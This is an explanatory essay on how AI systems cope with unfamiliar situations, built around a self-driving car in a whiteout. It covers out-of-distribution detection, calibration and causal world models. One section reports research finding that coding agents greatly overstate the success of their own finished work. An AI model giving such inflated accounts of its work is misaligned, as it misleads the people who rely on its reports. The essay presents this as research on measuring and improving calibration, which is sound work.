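The removal had left many other drawings in the training set, so this was weaker evidence of real generalisation than it looked. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore removed the whole style. The researchers labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions" such as drawings and paintings, and used it to assemble 57 million images that were almost all photographs. A CLIP model trained on these scored 22.0% on standard tests of renditions. A model trained on a random LAION sample of the same size, of which roughly 8% to 14% were renditions, scored 40.7%. The two models did about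 equally well on photographs. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the score on renditions to 40.5%.

The two studies are consistent if CLIP is good at recombining what it has learned. It may recognise a sketch of a dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, but it does much worse if its training included no drawings at all. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this explanation in 2023 as an open question, and the later result makes it more plausible without proving it. If it is right, training for the whiteout would need to include some snow, but not snow on every type of road. Broader training may also reduce the number of examples needed to learn a new condition, since models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score.

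Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation. That seems a little too strong, because the photograph-only model still recognised some drawings. The loss in performance from removing renditions was steady between 4 million and 57 million images, so they expect it to persist at larger scales. However, current models train on far more images, and nobody can repeat the experiment on a model without access to its training data.

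### Estimating what remains unseen

A developer who keeps collecting data would like to know how often something new will still turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, gives an answer from the log itself. Suppose a company has logged 1,000,000 scenes and sorted them by type of event, and 500 types occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next scene brings a new type is

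500 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 2,000.

To see why, we can remove one scene from the log at random. Its type is missing from the remaining 999,999 scenes only if it was one of the 500 whose type occurred once. If the next scene comes from the same source, it relates to the log in almost the same way as the removed scene relates to the rest. If type k has probability pₖ, the expected number of types seen exactly once in N scenes is Σ N · pₖ · (1 − pₖ)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by N gives Σ pₖ · (1 − pₖ)ᴺ⁻¹, the chance that a new scene has a type absent from N − 1 earlier ones.

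If a fleet records 20,000 scenes a day, about ten of them would at first be of new types. More data would lower this rate, perhaps slowly. If a log ten times as long contained 2,000 types seen only once (again an invented figure), the rate would be 1 in 5,000, which is only 60% lower.

The calculation assumes that scenes are independent and that the world keeps producing events in the same way, but neither assumption is reliable for driving. A twenty-minute whiteout may fill hundreds of consecutive scenes, so its type never appears just once, and the log looks more complete than it is. Counting each storm as one event would help. However events are counted, though, we can't use a log of summer driving to estimate how often winter brings something new, or a log from before electric scooters existed to predict their arrival. The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides events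 into types, and it doesn't indicate whether the next new type will be a man in a dinosaur costume or a collapsed bridge.

### Futures that nobody listed

In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) distinguished known unknowns, which a system can reason about explicitly, from unknown unknowns, which its models do not capture. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning has largely neglected unknown unknowns. "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. An agent is robust to Knightian uncertainty if it succeeds, or at least fails gracefully, in situations that nobody could have foreseen.

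The usual theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards, assumes that the world in use is the same as the world in training. Domain randomisation, which varies the training environment, relaxes this assumption, but the experimenter must still guess which variations will matter. Meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it will learn new ones quickly, has a similar weakness because the experimenter chooses the range of tasks.

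The standard objective also limits how far ahead the system looks. It adds up future rewards R with a discount γ below 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash 100 seconds away counts for about 1/23,000 as much as a crash now. Training on this objective gives a system almost no incentive to turn back before a mountain pass where a storm is forecast. Raising γ extends the horizon, but Lehman and colleagues note that it can slow learning.

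Training a system heavily for anticipated conditions can make it more fragile in others. An aircraft that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination is slightly more efficient, but it has no reserve if it is delayed or diverted. If hundreds of cars run the same policy and meet the same rare weather, they may also all fail on the same day.

Lehman and colleagues contrast this with biological evolution. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels from Europe reached the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and thrived in waters for which their ancestry had not directly prepared them. Evolution keeps producing varied organisms, and those that can't survive in their environment die out. Since organisms are part of one another's environment, their adaptations keep creating new surprises. The paper calls this process "diversify-and-filter", as opposed to machine learning's usual "anticipate-and-train".

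The comparison is persuasive as an existence proof but less so as a recipe. The famous invaders are the ones that succeeded, and the filter works by letting the failures die. Even trilobites, as the paper mentions, went extinct after more than 200 million years. A manufacturer can't release a thousand driving policies and keep those that don't crash. It could filter them in simulation, but its engineers would again be choosing which surprises the policies face. A more practical version might replay old driving logs in chronological order and favour the design methods whose policies coped best with events that first appeared after their training.

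In another of the paper's comparisons, people trained to drive in the United States manage in Britain, while a policy trained only on American data probably would not. This comparison is less fair to machines, because the American driver usually knows beforehand that the British drive on the left.

One objection is that scale and varied environments are already producing this robustness, and Lehman and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that very broad data and large networks capture a wide range of useful behaviour, and that ordinary situations may require nothing more. They also call the failures of current models a moving target, and models have since improved on one of their examples, the ARC puzzles that Chollet designed to test the learning of new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the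 first version. By then, developers had known the format for years, so the score is better evidence of progress on that kind of puzzle than of readiness for a kind nobody has thought of.

A more ambitious reply is to use training environments that keep generating new challenges. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines an open-ended system, roughly, as one that continues to surprise an observer who is learning from it, and links this to Knight's idea. Lehman and colleagues find the results so far impressive but mostly confined to one fixed class of environment. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) makes the same criticism, noting that nobody expects an agent that has learned Go to generalise to backgammon. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) proposes combining open-ended search,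 which would supply new solutions and objectives, with ordinary optimisation, which would exploit them.

Much of the disagreement depends on what kinds of unfamiliar situations models will meet. If most are new combinations of familiar parts, such as a sketch of a dog for a model trained on dogs and sketches separately, broader training should keep reducing failures. Developers take the same approach to values by training models on varied conflicts between them. Scale offers less assurance about situations with parts that appear nowhere in the data.

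### Springing changes on agents

SAIL-ON, the DARPA programme whose hierarchy of novelty appeared earlier, ran from 2019 to 2023 and tried to test directly whether agents were ready for surprises. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, explain that researchers had often designed both the agent and the novelties that tested it, so the novelties were not truly unexpected. The programme therefore put a firewall between ten teams that built agents and six that evaluated them. The tests included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, the pole-balancing task CartPole and image recognition. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains, plus a military domain. A novelty in chess, for example, might be that captured pieces return to the board after a delay.

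Each trial began with normal games. At a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators changed something, and the games continued. A strong conventional agent with no means of adapting to novelty, the baseline, played through the same change. The evaluators recorded how often an agent noticed the change, how many games it needed to do so and how often it raised a false alarm beforehand. They also measured its play with two ratios:

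reaction = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it,

improvement = agent's performance after / (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after).

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of games before the change and 30% after it, while the agent wins 60% after. The reaction score is 0.75 and the improvement score is 0.67, where 0.5 would mean no advantage over the baseline. Both scores are necessary because an agent that wins 4% of games when the baseline wins 2% also has an improvement score of 0.67, even though it wins almost no games.

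Several agents planned with an internal model of the game. When events differed from the model's predictions, the agents looked for a change to the model that would explain the difference, then planned again. Holder and colleagues summarise the programme's three evaluations as lessons rather than scores. Agents improved at detecting novelty and adapting to it, but being able to characterise a novelty did not significantly help an agent adapt to it. People still did better than agents in NovPhy, a set of physical novelties in a version of Angry Birds, though those comparisons predate the current generation of models.

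These tests were still easier than driving in a whiteout for the first time. The builders knew the eight general types of change, though not which specific changes to expect. The agents could also play many games after a change, while a driver may get only one attempt. The evaluators separately reported scores for the first tenth of those games, which come closer to the driver's situation. Secrecy also made the results harder for other scientists to verify.

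How well agents coped with a change did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it. Some agents that never adapted were resilient anyway, because their way of playing did not rely on whatever had changed. Similarly, a car that always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see would slow down in a whiteout without having to recognise snow.

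## Recognising an unfamiliar situation

Most driving policies keep a normal speed in normal conditions, so they need some signal that conditions have changed. An OOD detector is meant to provide this signal by scoring how unfamiliar each input is and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### From input to alarm

When a camera frame x arrives, the detector computes a number s(x), which should be higher the less the frame resembles the training data. It compares this number with a threshold τ:

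raise an alarm if s(x) ≥ τ.

Engineers can set the threshold using familiar data kept back from training. If they rank 10,000 clear-weather frames by score and put τ at the 500th highest, the detector will raise a false alarm on about 5% of such frames. They can't estimate how many unfamiliar frames it will catch in this way, because they have few or none to test. A common measure of a detector's quality is its AUROC, the probability that a random new input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

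Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score. The simplest uses the classifier's highest class probability:

s(x) = 1 − maxₖ p(k | x).

A network's confidence score can be used to detect unfamiliar images, on the assumption that it will be lower for images unlike those in the training data. Li and colleagues note that this score still competes with the best alternatives on standard tests, even though networks can assign nearly full confidence to random noise.

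Because class probabilities depend only on the gaps between the network's raw scores, fₖ, scores of 12, 6 and 6 give the same top probability, 99.5%, as scores of 3, −3 and −3. The energy score also reflects their size:

s(x) = −log Σₖ exp fₖ(x).

The value is about −12 for the first input and −3 for the second, so the second counts as less familiar. This makes sense if unfamiliar images produce weaker signals inside the network, as Kang and colleagues found. The measure fails for inputs so large that the raw scores grow with them.

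A third kind of score ignores the network's answer and uses its features z, the numbers in the layer just before the answer. Engineers compute the average features μₖ of each category, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and which of them vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category:

s(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

This score measures distance relative to the usual variation. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 for a feature with a standard deviation of 10.

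Engineers can also train several networks on the same task, an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree:

s(x) = H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of H(each network's probabilities),

where H is entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread. Suppose two networks judge whether the car should brake. If both give a probability of 50%, both terms are 1 bit and the score is zero, because the networks agree that the frame is ambiguous. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but each network's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the score is 0.92. The training data have left the answer open, and the two networks have filled the gap differently.

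The most direct approach is to train a generative model to estimate p(x), the probability density of an image x under the training distribution, and use −log p(x) as the score for how unfamiliar the image is. However, Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that such models can assign higher density to images from outside the training distribution than to images from within it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to the models' sensitivity to low-level image statistics.

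An image can have a high likelihood under a distribution that would almost never produce it. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels that vary independently around mid-grey, each following a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. The log of the image's density is a constant minus half the sum of the squared deviations from mid-grey. That sum is about 1,000 for a typical image and zero for a uniform grey one, so the uniform image has a density about e⁵⁰⁰ times higher. A whiteout also removes most of the variation from a frame, so the frame's likelihood might be as high as that of an ordinary one.

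### Rare events and false alarms

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when new situations are rare. Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 is new, and a detector catches 95% of new scenes but also raises an alarm on 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 scenes, it catches 95 of the 100 new ones and raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900, or about 53 for every correct alarm. A person who has to respond to all of them may soon stop paying attention.

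The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. Raising the threshold lowers that rate, but it also makes the detector miss more new scenes.

Other information, such as a weather forecast, can help the car interpret an alarm. If snow is forecast and 1 scene in 10 is likely to be new, the same detector's alarms are right 68% of the time. The car can also wait for repeated alarms, since a whiteout lasts for many frames. If errors on successive frames were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false alarms in 100,000 scenes from 4,995 to about 12, while still catching 86 of the 100 new scenes. In practice the gain would be smaller, because an odd billboard stays in view for several frames and can cause a false alarm in each.

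### What the scores measure

Real detectors can be much worse than the one in this example. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Scores based on the classifier's output, such as highest probability and energy, missed over 60% of OOD images on average. At that miss rate, fewer than 40 of the roughly 5,000 alarms in the example would be correct.

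Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fix the problem, because these methods measure the wrong thing. The highest class probability reflects how strongly a classifier favours one of its categories over the others, not whether the image belongs to any of them. Classifiers had low confidence on some ImageNet photographs that contain several objects and have more than one valid label, even though these photographs came from the training distribution. The scores barely separated them from OOD images, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of their categories, as about familiar images.

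Feature distance fails when the network has not learned the features that would distinguish a new object. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537.

Training a classifier on the features of both familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) images shows the best result that any feature-based detector could achieve. Developers can't do this in practice because they don't have the OOD images in advance. Even when trained on both kinds of image, the classifier could not fully separate them. On a difficult test set, over 5% error remained even for a very large model trained on internet-scale data.

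A classifier can be given an extra category for "anything else" and trained on examples of it, but the category may not catch everything that belongs there. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, but was unreliable with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Likewise, a developer who trains such a category on fog and flooded roads can't assume that it will also catch an overturned trailer.

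Another remedy is to train the network to give low-confidence predictions on a broad set of unfamiliar images. In one experiment, this improved detection of new categories on most tests but lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in altered images. Detection and generalisation can therefore conflict. For example, a car's network trained to have low confidence on unfamiliar frames may also have low confidence on frames it could have handled.

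Another objection to ensembles is that their networks disagree less as the training set grows, even though new situations remain just as new. One experiment shows this for a simple final layer on top of fixed features. It is less clear that the same must happen in full networks, which have many more ways to fit the same data. Even so, an ensemble casts doubt on a shortcut such as "follow the lane lines" only if some of its networks learned a different rule, and networks with the same data and training method may all learn the shortcut.

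Generative models have yet another problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is new are

[p(x | new) / p(x | familiar)] · [P(new) / P(familiar)].

A model of the training images estimates only p(x | familiar). Li and colleagues show how this can mislead a detector, using a single measurement with a variance of 1 that averages 0 in familiar situations and 2 in new ones. Scoring each reading by its likelihood under the true familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86. This score also flags very low readings, although new situations rarely produce them. A badly wrong model centred far below zero flags only high readings and approaches an AUROC of 0.92. A more accurate model of the training data can therefore be a worse detector.

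Jaziri and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Zhen Fang and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied CLIP) showing that no method can learn to detect OOD inputs for every possible pair of familiar and new distributions. Learning becomes possible only with an assumption about how the two distributions are related or a restriction on the rules the detector may use.

An image-based detector can't reliably recognise a new situation that looks like a familiar one. Suppose that 20% of new situations, such as black ice that looks like a wet road, produce images with the same distribution as familiar ones. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag only 5% of those situations, so even if it catches all the others, it will catch 81% of new situations overall (0.8 + 0.2 · 0.05). More training images wouldn't raise this limit, but a sensor that measures grip might.

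A single score also does not show what kind of change has occurred. Jaziri and colleagues tested several detectors on images with different kinds of shift. The detectors usually distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but their scores were much less accurate for identifying the kind of shift. The researchers also prove that, under mild conditions, different distributions can produce the same scores. For example, mud on the lens and a whiteout could get the same score but require different responses. Their own method takes several measurements at different stages as a generative model reconstructs an image, and they report that it can both detect a shift and identify its kind.

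The "wrong questions" argument is strongest for new categories that resemble old ones. A whiteout should be much easier to detect, at least for a detector designed with snow in mind, since even a simple measure of contrast would separate most white frames from clear ones. Building one detector for every kind of unfamiliar situation is the difficult part.

### Unfamiliarity and likely failure

Developers usually care more about whether a system will handle an input badly than about whether the input is unlike the training data. In a driving system, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag harmless lane lines in a new colour, but not low sun that appeared in training and still causes mistakes.

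Some methods try to predict directly how often a classifier will fail on new data. One of them first tests the classifier on familiar data with known answers. If the classifier gets 90% right, engineers find the confidence level that 90% of its answers exceed. If only 60% of its answers on new, unlabelled images exceed that level, the method predicts an accuracy of 60%.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets. Most worked well on artificially corrupted images, which earlier studies had mainly used, but they generally failed on natural shifts such as a change of camera location, background or style. Success on images with added noise is therefore weak evidence that a method will predict how well a self-driving car performs in a new country.

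### Confidence in language models

As with CLIP, outsiders can't inspect the training data of most language models, so researchers tend to ask whether a model's confidence predicts its errors. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. Most models were badly overconfident, assigning probabilities above 95% even when only 60% of their answers were right. More accurate models were no better calibrated.

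Yet wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones. A model that gave every right answer 90% and every wrong answer 80% would be poorly calibrated, but a threshold of 85% would separate the two perfectly. AUROC, which measures this separation, ranged from 0.525 for the weakest model, Falcon 7B, to 0.842 for GPT-4o, and tended to be higher for more accurate models.

Plaut and colleagues then used 20 questions with known answers to choose a threshold below which a model would abstain. They gave one point for a right answer and deducted two for a wrong one. On a scale where 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2.5 to 27.9, but GPT-4o's rose only from 59.9 to 61.4, partly because it made fewer mistakes to begin with.

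Overconfidence may come from the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, notes that earlier work found models well calibrated before this training, and concludes that the training distorts information about uncertainty without erasing it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* similarly found that models without this training were well calibrated on open-ended questions when researchers judged answers by meaning.

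Plaut and colleagues could not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because the provider did not release the necessary probabilities. Later studies instead asked models to state their confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 models, five of them reasoning models. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones, which is a problem in unfamiliar situations because those are likely to be hard.

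The reasoning models did better on one of the tests, in which a model guesses a person's age at death and estimates the chance that the guess is within a certain number of years. Their average confidence was 53.5% and they were right 54.2% of the time, while the other models averaged 66.5% confidence and were right 52.8% of the time. In this test, though, the difficulty is visible in the question, because a guess that must be within one year is harder to get right than one that may be 20 years out. The difficulty of a new situation may be less obvious.

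More reasoning doesn't always help either. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that longer reasoning can inflate the confidence a model states. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which concerns whether the model can solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which concerns whether a particular answer is right.

Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, have shown larger gaps. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models, since replaced by newer ones, on 100 programming tasks each. Another copy of the same model then inspected the finished work and estimated its chance of success.

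| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Estimates made before work began separated successes from failures slightly better for all three models, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. During the work, confidence usually fell, but about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but for the GPT model it only lowered all the estimates by a similar amount, and a simple statistical correction worked better.

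Training can improve an agent's estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to state, at every step, the probability c that it would complete its task. The reward was

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average and stating 90% earns only 0.43, so the agent does best by stating the true chance. In a simulation of household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

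The trained agent could estimate from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. On recorded attempts, a predictor that used only the number of steps and the length of the output did at least as well in two of three environments. The agent may therefore have learned mostly which kinds of task it tends to fail, which would be of limited use for new kinds of task. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) offers some evidence that calibration can carry over to other tasks. Its method, which examines the whole course of an attempt, was trained on varied tasks and had the lowest calibration error on a separate set.

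### Familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations

A whiteout changes nearly every pixel, so it gives a detector plenty of evidence that the scene is unfamiliar. Suppose instead that, on a clear day, the car follows a lorry carrying traffic lights. The road, the lorry and the traffic lights are all familiar, so a network that identifies one object at a time will classify each with high confidence, and each will have features close to its category's average. But the car may slow down for the lights on the lorry, or fail to respond to a real signal because of them.

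A lorry carrying traffic lights is an unfamiliar combination of familiar objects. If lorries appear in 10% of frames and traffic lights in 20%, a detector that treats them as independent will estimate that both appear in 2% of frames, and will not flag the scene as unusual. To flag it, the detector must also represent how the objects are related, in particular that the lights are on the lorry.

A detector that flagged every new combination would raise far too many alarms. With 1,000 kinds of object, there are about 500,000 possible pairs and 166 million groups of three. Most would be missing from any training set, and most would be harmless. A lorry carrying garden chairs may be as new to the car as one carrying traffic lights, but it needs no special treatment.

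There is little direct evidence on how well detectors handle such cases. Plaut reports that in the video game CoinRun, where a familiar coin was put in a new place, some sophisticated detectors did no better than asking for help at random. He suggests that this change is subtler than the ones researchers usually study. Familiar things in unusual places also matter on real roads. Plaut cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a self-driving car and a pedestrian collided partly because the car could not identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

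Motion may be a more reliable sign than appearance that the traffic lights are a lorry's load. A traffic light fixed beside the road gets closer at the car's speed, while one on a lorry ahead can stay at the same distance for minutes. A system that predicts how objects should move could detect this difference without having seen such a load before, and without treating the garden chairs as a problem.

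## Working out what to do from general knowledge

A driver who notices that a whiteout has hidden the road still has to decide what to do. Someone who has never driven in one has no habit to rely on, but knows that heavy things take time to stop, that ice is slippery and that other people can't see through the snow either. These facts are enough to work out a sensible response.

### A safe speed

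Anything could be standing just beyond the last visible stretch of road, including a crashed car. The driver should therefore be able to stop within the visible distance, d. During the driver's reaction time, t, a car at speed v travels v·t. Friction then slows it by at most μg each second, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ is a measure of the tyres' grip, so braking takes a further v²/(2μg). The speed is safe if

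v·t + v²/(2μg) ≤ d,

and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = μg · (√(t² + 2d/(μg)) − t).

Suppose the driver can see 20 m, reacts in 1.5 seconds and is on packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, though real grip varies a good deal. The highest safe speed is then about 23 km/h. From 100 km/h the car would need about 238 m to stop. It would hit a stationary truck 20 m ahead in under three-quarters of a second, before the driver had touched the brake.

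The same formula covers other conditions, again with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and assumed values for grip:

| Conditions | Visible distance | Grip (μ) | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiteout, packed snow | 20 m | 0.2 | 23 km/h |
| Whiteout, ice | 20 m | 0.1 | 18 km/h |
| Thicker whiteout, packed snow | 10 m | 0.2 | 14 km/h |
| Smoke across a dry road | 20 m | 0.7 | 33 km/h |
| Clear day, dry road | 150 m | 0.7 | 130 km/h |

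Halving the distance a driver can see lowers the safe speed more than halving the tyres' grip does, because the car covers much of a short distance before the driver starts to brake.

Michigan law requires drivers to satisfy this inequality. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code* (1949) forbids driving too fast to stop within the "assured, clear distance ahead". It also forbids driving more slowly than is reasonable for the traffic and the road, which matters when another car is behind.

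### The car behind

If stopping distance were the only concern, the safest speed would be zero. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a default close to this for self-driving cars: when a novel object appears, slow down as soon as possible to avoid hitting it. This is reasonable on an empty road, but on a motorway in a whiteout the car could be hit from behind, because the following driver also sees only 20 m and also needs 1.5 seconds to react.

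Let the car in front move at a steady speed u and the car behind at w. The gap closes at the rate w − u, so the driver behind can avoid a collision only if

(w − u)·t + (w − u)²/(2μg) ≤ d.

This is the earlier inequality with w − u in place of v, so the car behind can be at most 23 km/h faster than the car in front. Anyone approaching a stopped car at more than 23 km/h will hit it, but if the car is moving at 23 km/h, a driver approaching at up to 46 km/h can still slow down in time. A driver approaching at 60 km/h would hit a stopped car at the full 60 km/h, but would hit the moving one at a relative speed of about 34 km/h. Creeping forward is therefore safer than stopping in the lane, but it is still dangerous.

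Hard braking creates a large difference in speed before the driver behind can respond, and it uses grip that the front car may need for steering. But with gentle braking, the car spends longer at speeds too high to stop within the distance the driver can see. Slowing from 100 to 23 km/h at 1 m/s² takes about 21 seconds and 365 m, compared with 11 seconds and 186 m at the limit of grip. A driver who sees the snow coming can avoid much of this conflict by slowing down before reaching it, while the brake lights are still visible from behind.

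No speed removes the danger of being hit from behind, so the driver should leave the road if possible, ideally at an exit leading to a car park. The hard shoulder is out of the traffic lane, but other drivers who can no longer see the lane lines may drift onto it, or follow a parked car's lights, thinking it is moving. To choose between the shoulder and the lane, the driver therefore also has to estimate how likely an accident is in each.

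### What the authorities advise

Official advice mostly agrees with this solution. The US National Weather Service tells people to delay travel during a snow squall, a short and intense burst of snow and wind, because there is "no safe place on the highway". It tells drivers who can't leave the road in time to slow down, switch on headlights and hazard lights, leave plenty of room ahead, and avoid slamming on the brakes, which could cause a skid or a chain-reaction crash. NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, advises drivers without an exit nearby to keep moving towards a place where they can safely leave the road.

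In its driving tips, the National Weather Service also recommends turning off cruise control on slippery roads, because it will accelerate to maintain the set speed if the car starts to skid. Like the habit that fails in the whiteout, cruise control keeps the speed constant whether or not that speed still makes sense.

Authorities disagree about whether drivers should stop on the shoulder. The National Weather Service's *Social Media* page tells drivers who can't exit in time to pull over and, when it is safe, to get out and move as far from the road as possible. In *Snow Squall Safety*, Jumper (2020), writing as state meteorologist at Pennsylvania's emergency management agency, advises against pulling over beside a highway because other cars may hit the parked one. Jumper advises drivers who have to stop to stay in the vehicle if that is the safest option.

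Either could be right, depending on the place. Walking away makes sense if there is an open field beside the road, but not on a bridge, where there is nowhere to go except along the traffic. Physics alone doesn't settle the question, but the driver can use it to work out what to find out, such as whether there is room beyond the shoulder and whether cars are still arriving.

### What the solution uses

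The driver can learn the parts of this solution from different experiences, none of which covers all of it. Driving on wet roads or slipping on an icy pavement shows that grip affects braking. An evening in fog shows that a driver may not see another car until it is close.

To combine them, the driver needs a world model, an internal representation of how the world works that can predict the results of untried actions. In the whiteout, the model has to include a truck that the driver can't see and the truck's driver, who can't see either. It then has to predict what will happen if the car stops in front of the truck.

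The driver also keeps the goal of getting everyone there unharmed, but stops trying to hold 100 km/h, which was only a means to that goal.

Finally, the driver has to be ready to revise the answer, because it rests on guesses. The driver can roughly measure grip by braking gently. If the tyres start to slip when the car is losing only 1 m/s each second, μ is about 0.1, and the safe speed is 18 km/h rather than 23. If headlights appear in the mirror and approach quickly, the driver may have to use the shoulder after all.

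### Habit and deliberate thought

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes this ability using psychologists' distinction between two kinds of thinking. According to TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019), an account of a lecture he gave that year, "system 1" is what people do intuitively and by habit, without being able to explain it. "System 2" is slower and conscious, and includes planning and reasoning. A driver can navigate a familiar neighbourhood by system 1 while chatting to a passenger, but needs system 2 to read the signs and consult a map in an unfamiliar one.

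In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), an interview by the cognitive scientist Stephen Hanson, Bengio gives the example of someone who has driven only in North America and rents a car in London. The laws of physics are the same there and people mostly behave as they do at home, but one traffic law is different. Driving by habit would cause an accident, so the visitor keeps the changed rule in mind and checks each impulse against it.

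Bengio concludes that working out what to do in a new situation requires knowledge in separate pieces, each describing how some cause produces its effect. A driver visiting a country where traffic keeps to the other side can then replace that one rule without relearning how to brake. A network that stores everything as one mass of connections has no obvious place to make that change. On the theory Bengio prefers, the brain is a single network whose parts exchange information through a narrow channel, and deliberate thought is whatever passes through that channel, not the work of a separate part of the brain. The channel carries little at once, so conscious explanations involve only a few causes at a time. Bengio accepts that such explanations are often wrong because the world is more complicated, and treats them as hypotheses to test.

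Driving in the whiteout is harder than driving in London in one respect, because the driver has to find out which knowledge no longer applies before replacing it, whereas the visitor to London already knows which rule has changed. The driver in the snow may notice that they can't see far but not that the tyres have less grip.

Bengio said in 2022 that machine learning had nothing like this ability yet. AI models have changed a great deal since then, and experiments are needed to find out whether they now have it.

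### Does adapting require knowledge of causes?

Bengio's argument for causal knowledge is informal, but *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that supports part of it. A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict the effect of intervening on one of them. Richens and Everitt show that if an agent makes good decisions after a sufficiently wide range of such interventions, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its performance.

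An example with invented numbers shows how decisions can reveal a model. A road authority decides each night whether to open a mountain pass, without knowing whether it is icy. Opening scores +1 if there is no ice and −4 if there is, and closing scores 0. If r is the probability of ice, opening scores 1 − 5r on average, so the authority should open the pass only when r is below 0.2.

Suppose someone tells the authority that, with probability q, a crew will clear any ice before morning. If the original probability of ice was p, the new one is (1 − q)·p. A well-informed authority keeps the pass closed when q is low and opens it once q is high enough. If it first opens the pass at q = 0.5, then 0.5 · p = 0.2, so an observer can work out from the authority's decisions alone that p is 0.4.

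The observer can also learn about causes in this way. Suppose someone could force the night to be frosty, and the authority then changed its decision at q = 0.75. Since 0.25 · p = 0.2, the probability of ice on a night with forced frost must be 0.8, twice the usual figure. The observer can therefore infer from the authority's decisions that frost causes ice, and how strongly. The theorem extends this method to whole networks of variables, including ones that the agent never observes.

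The accuracy of the reconstructed model depends on the agent's regret, δ, which is the gap between its average score and the best possible. If δ is zero after every intervention, the model is exact. For small δ, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well after any of these interventions.

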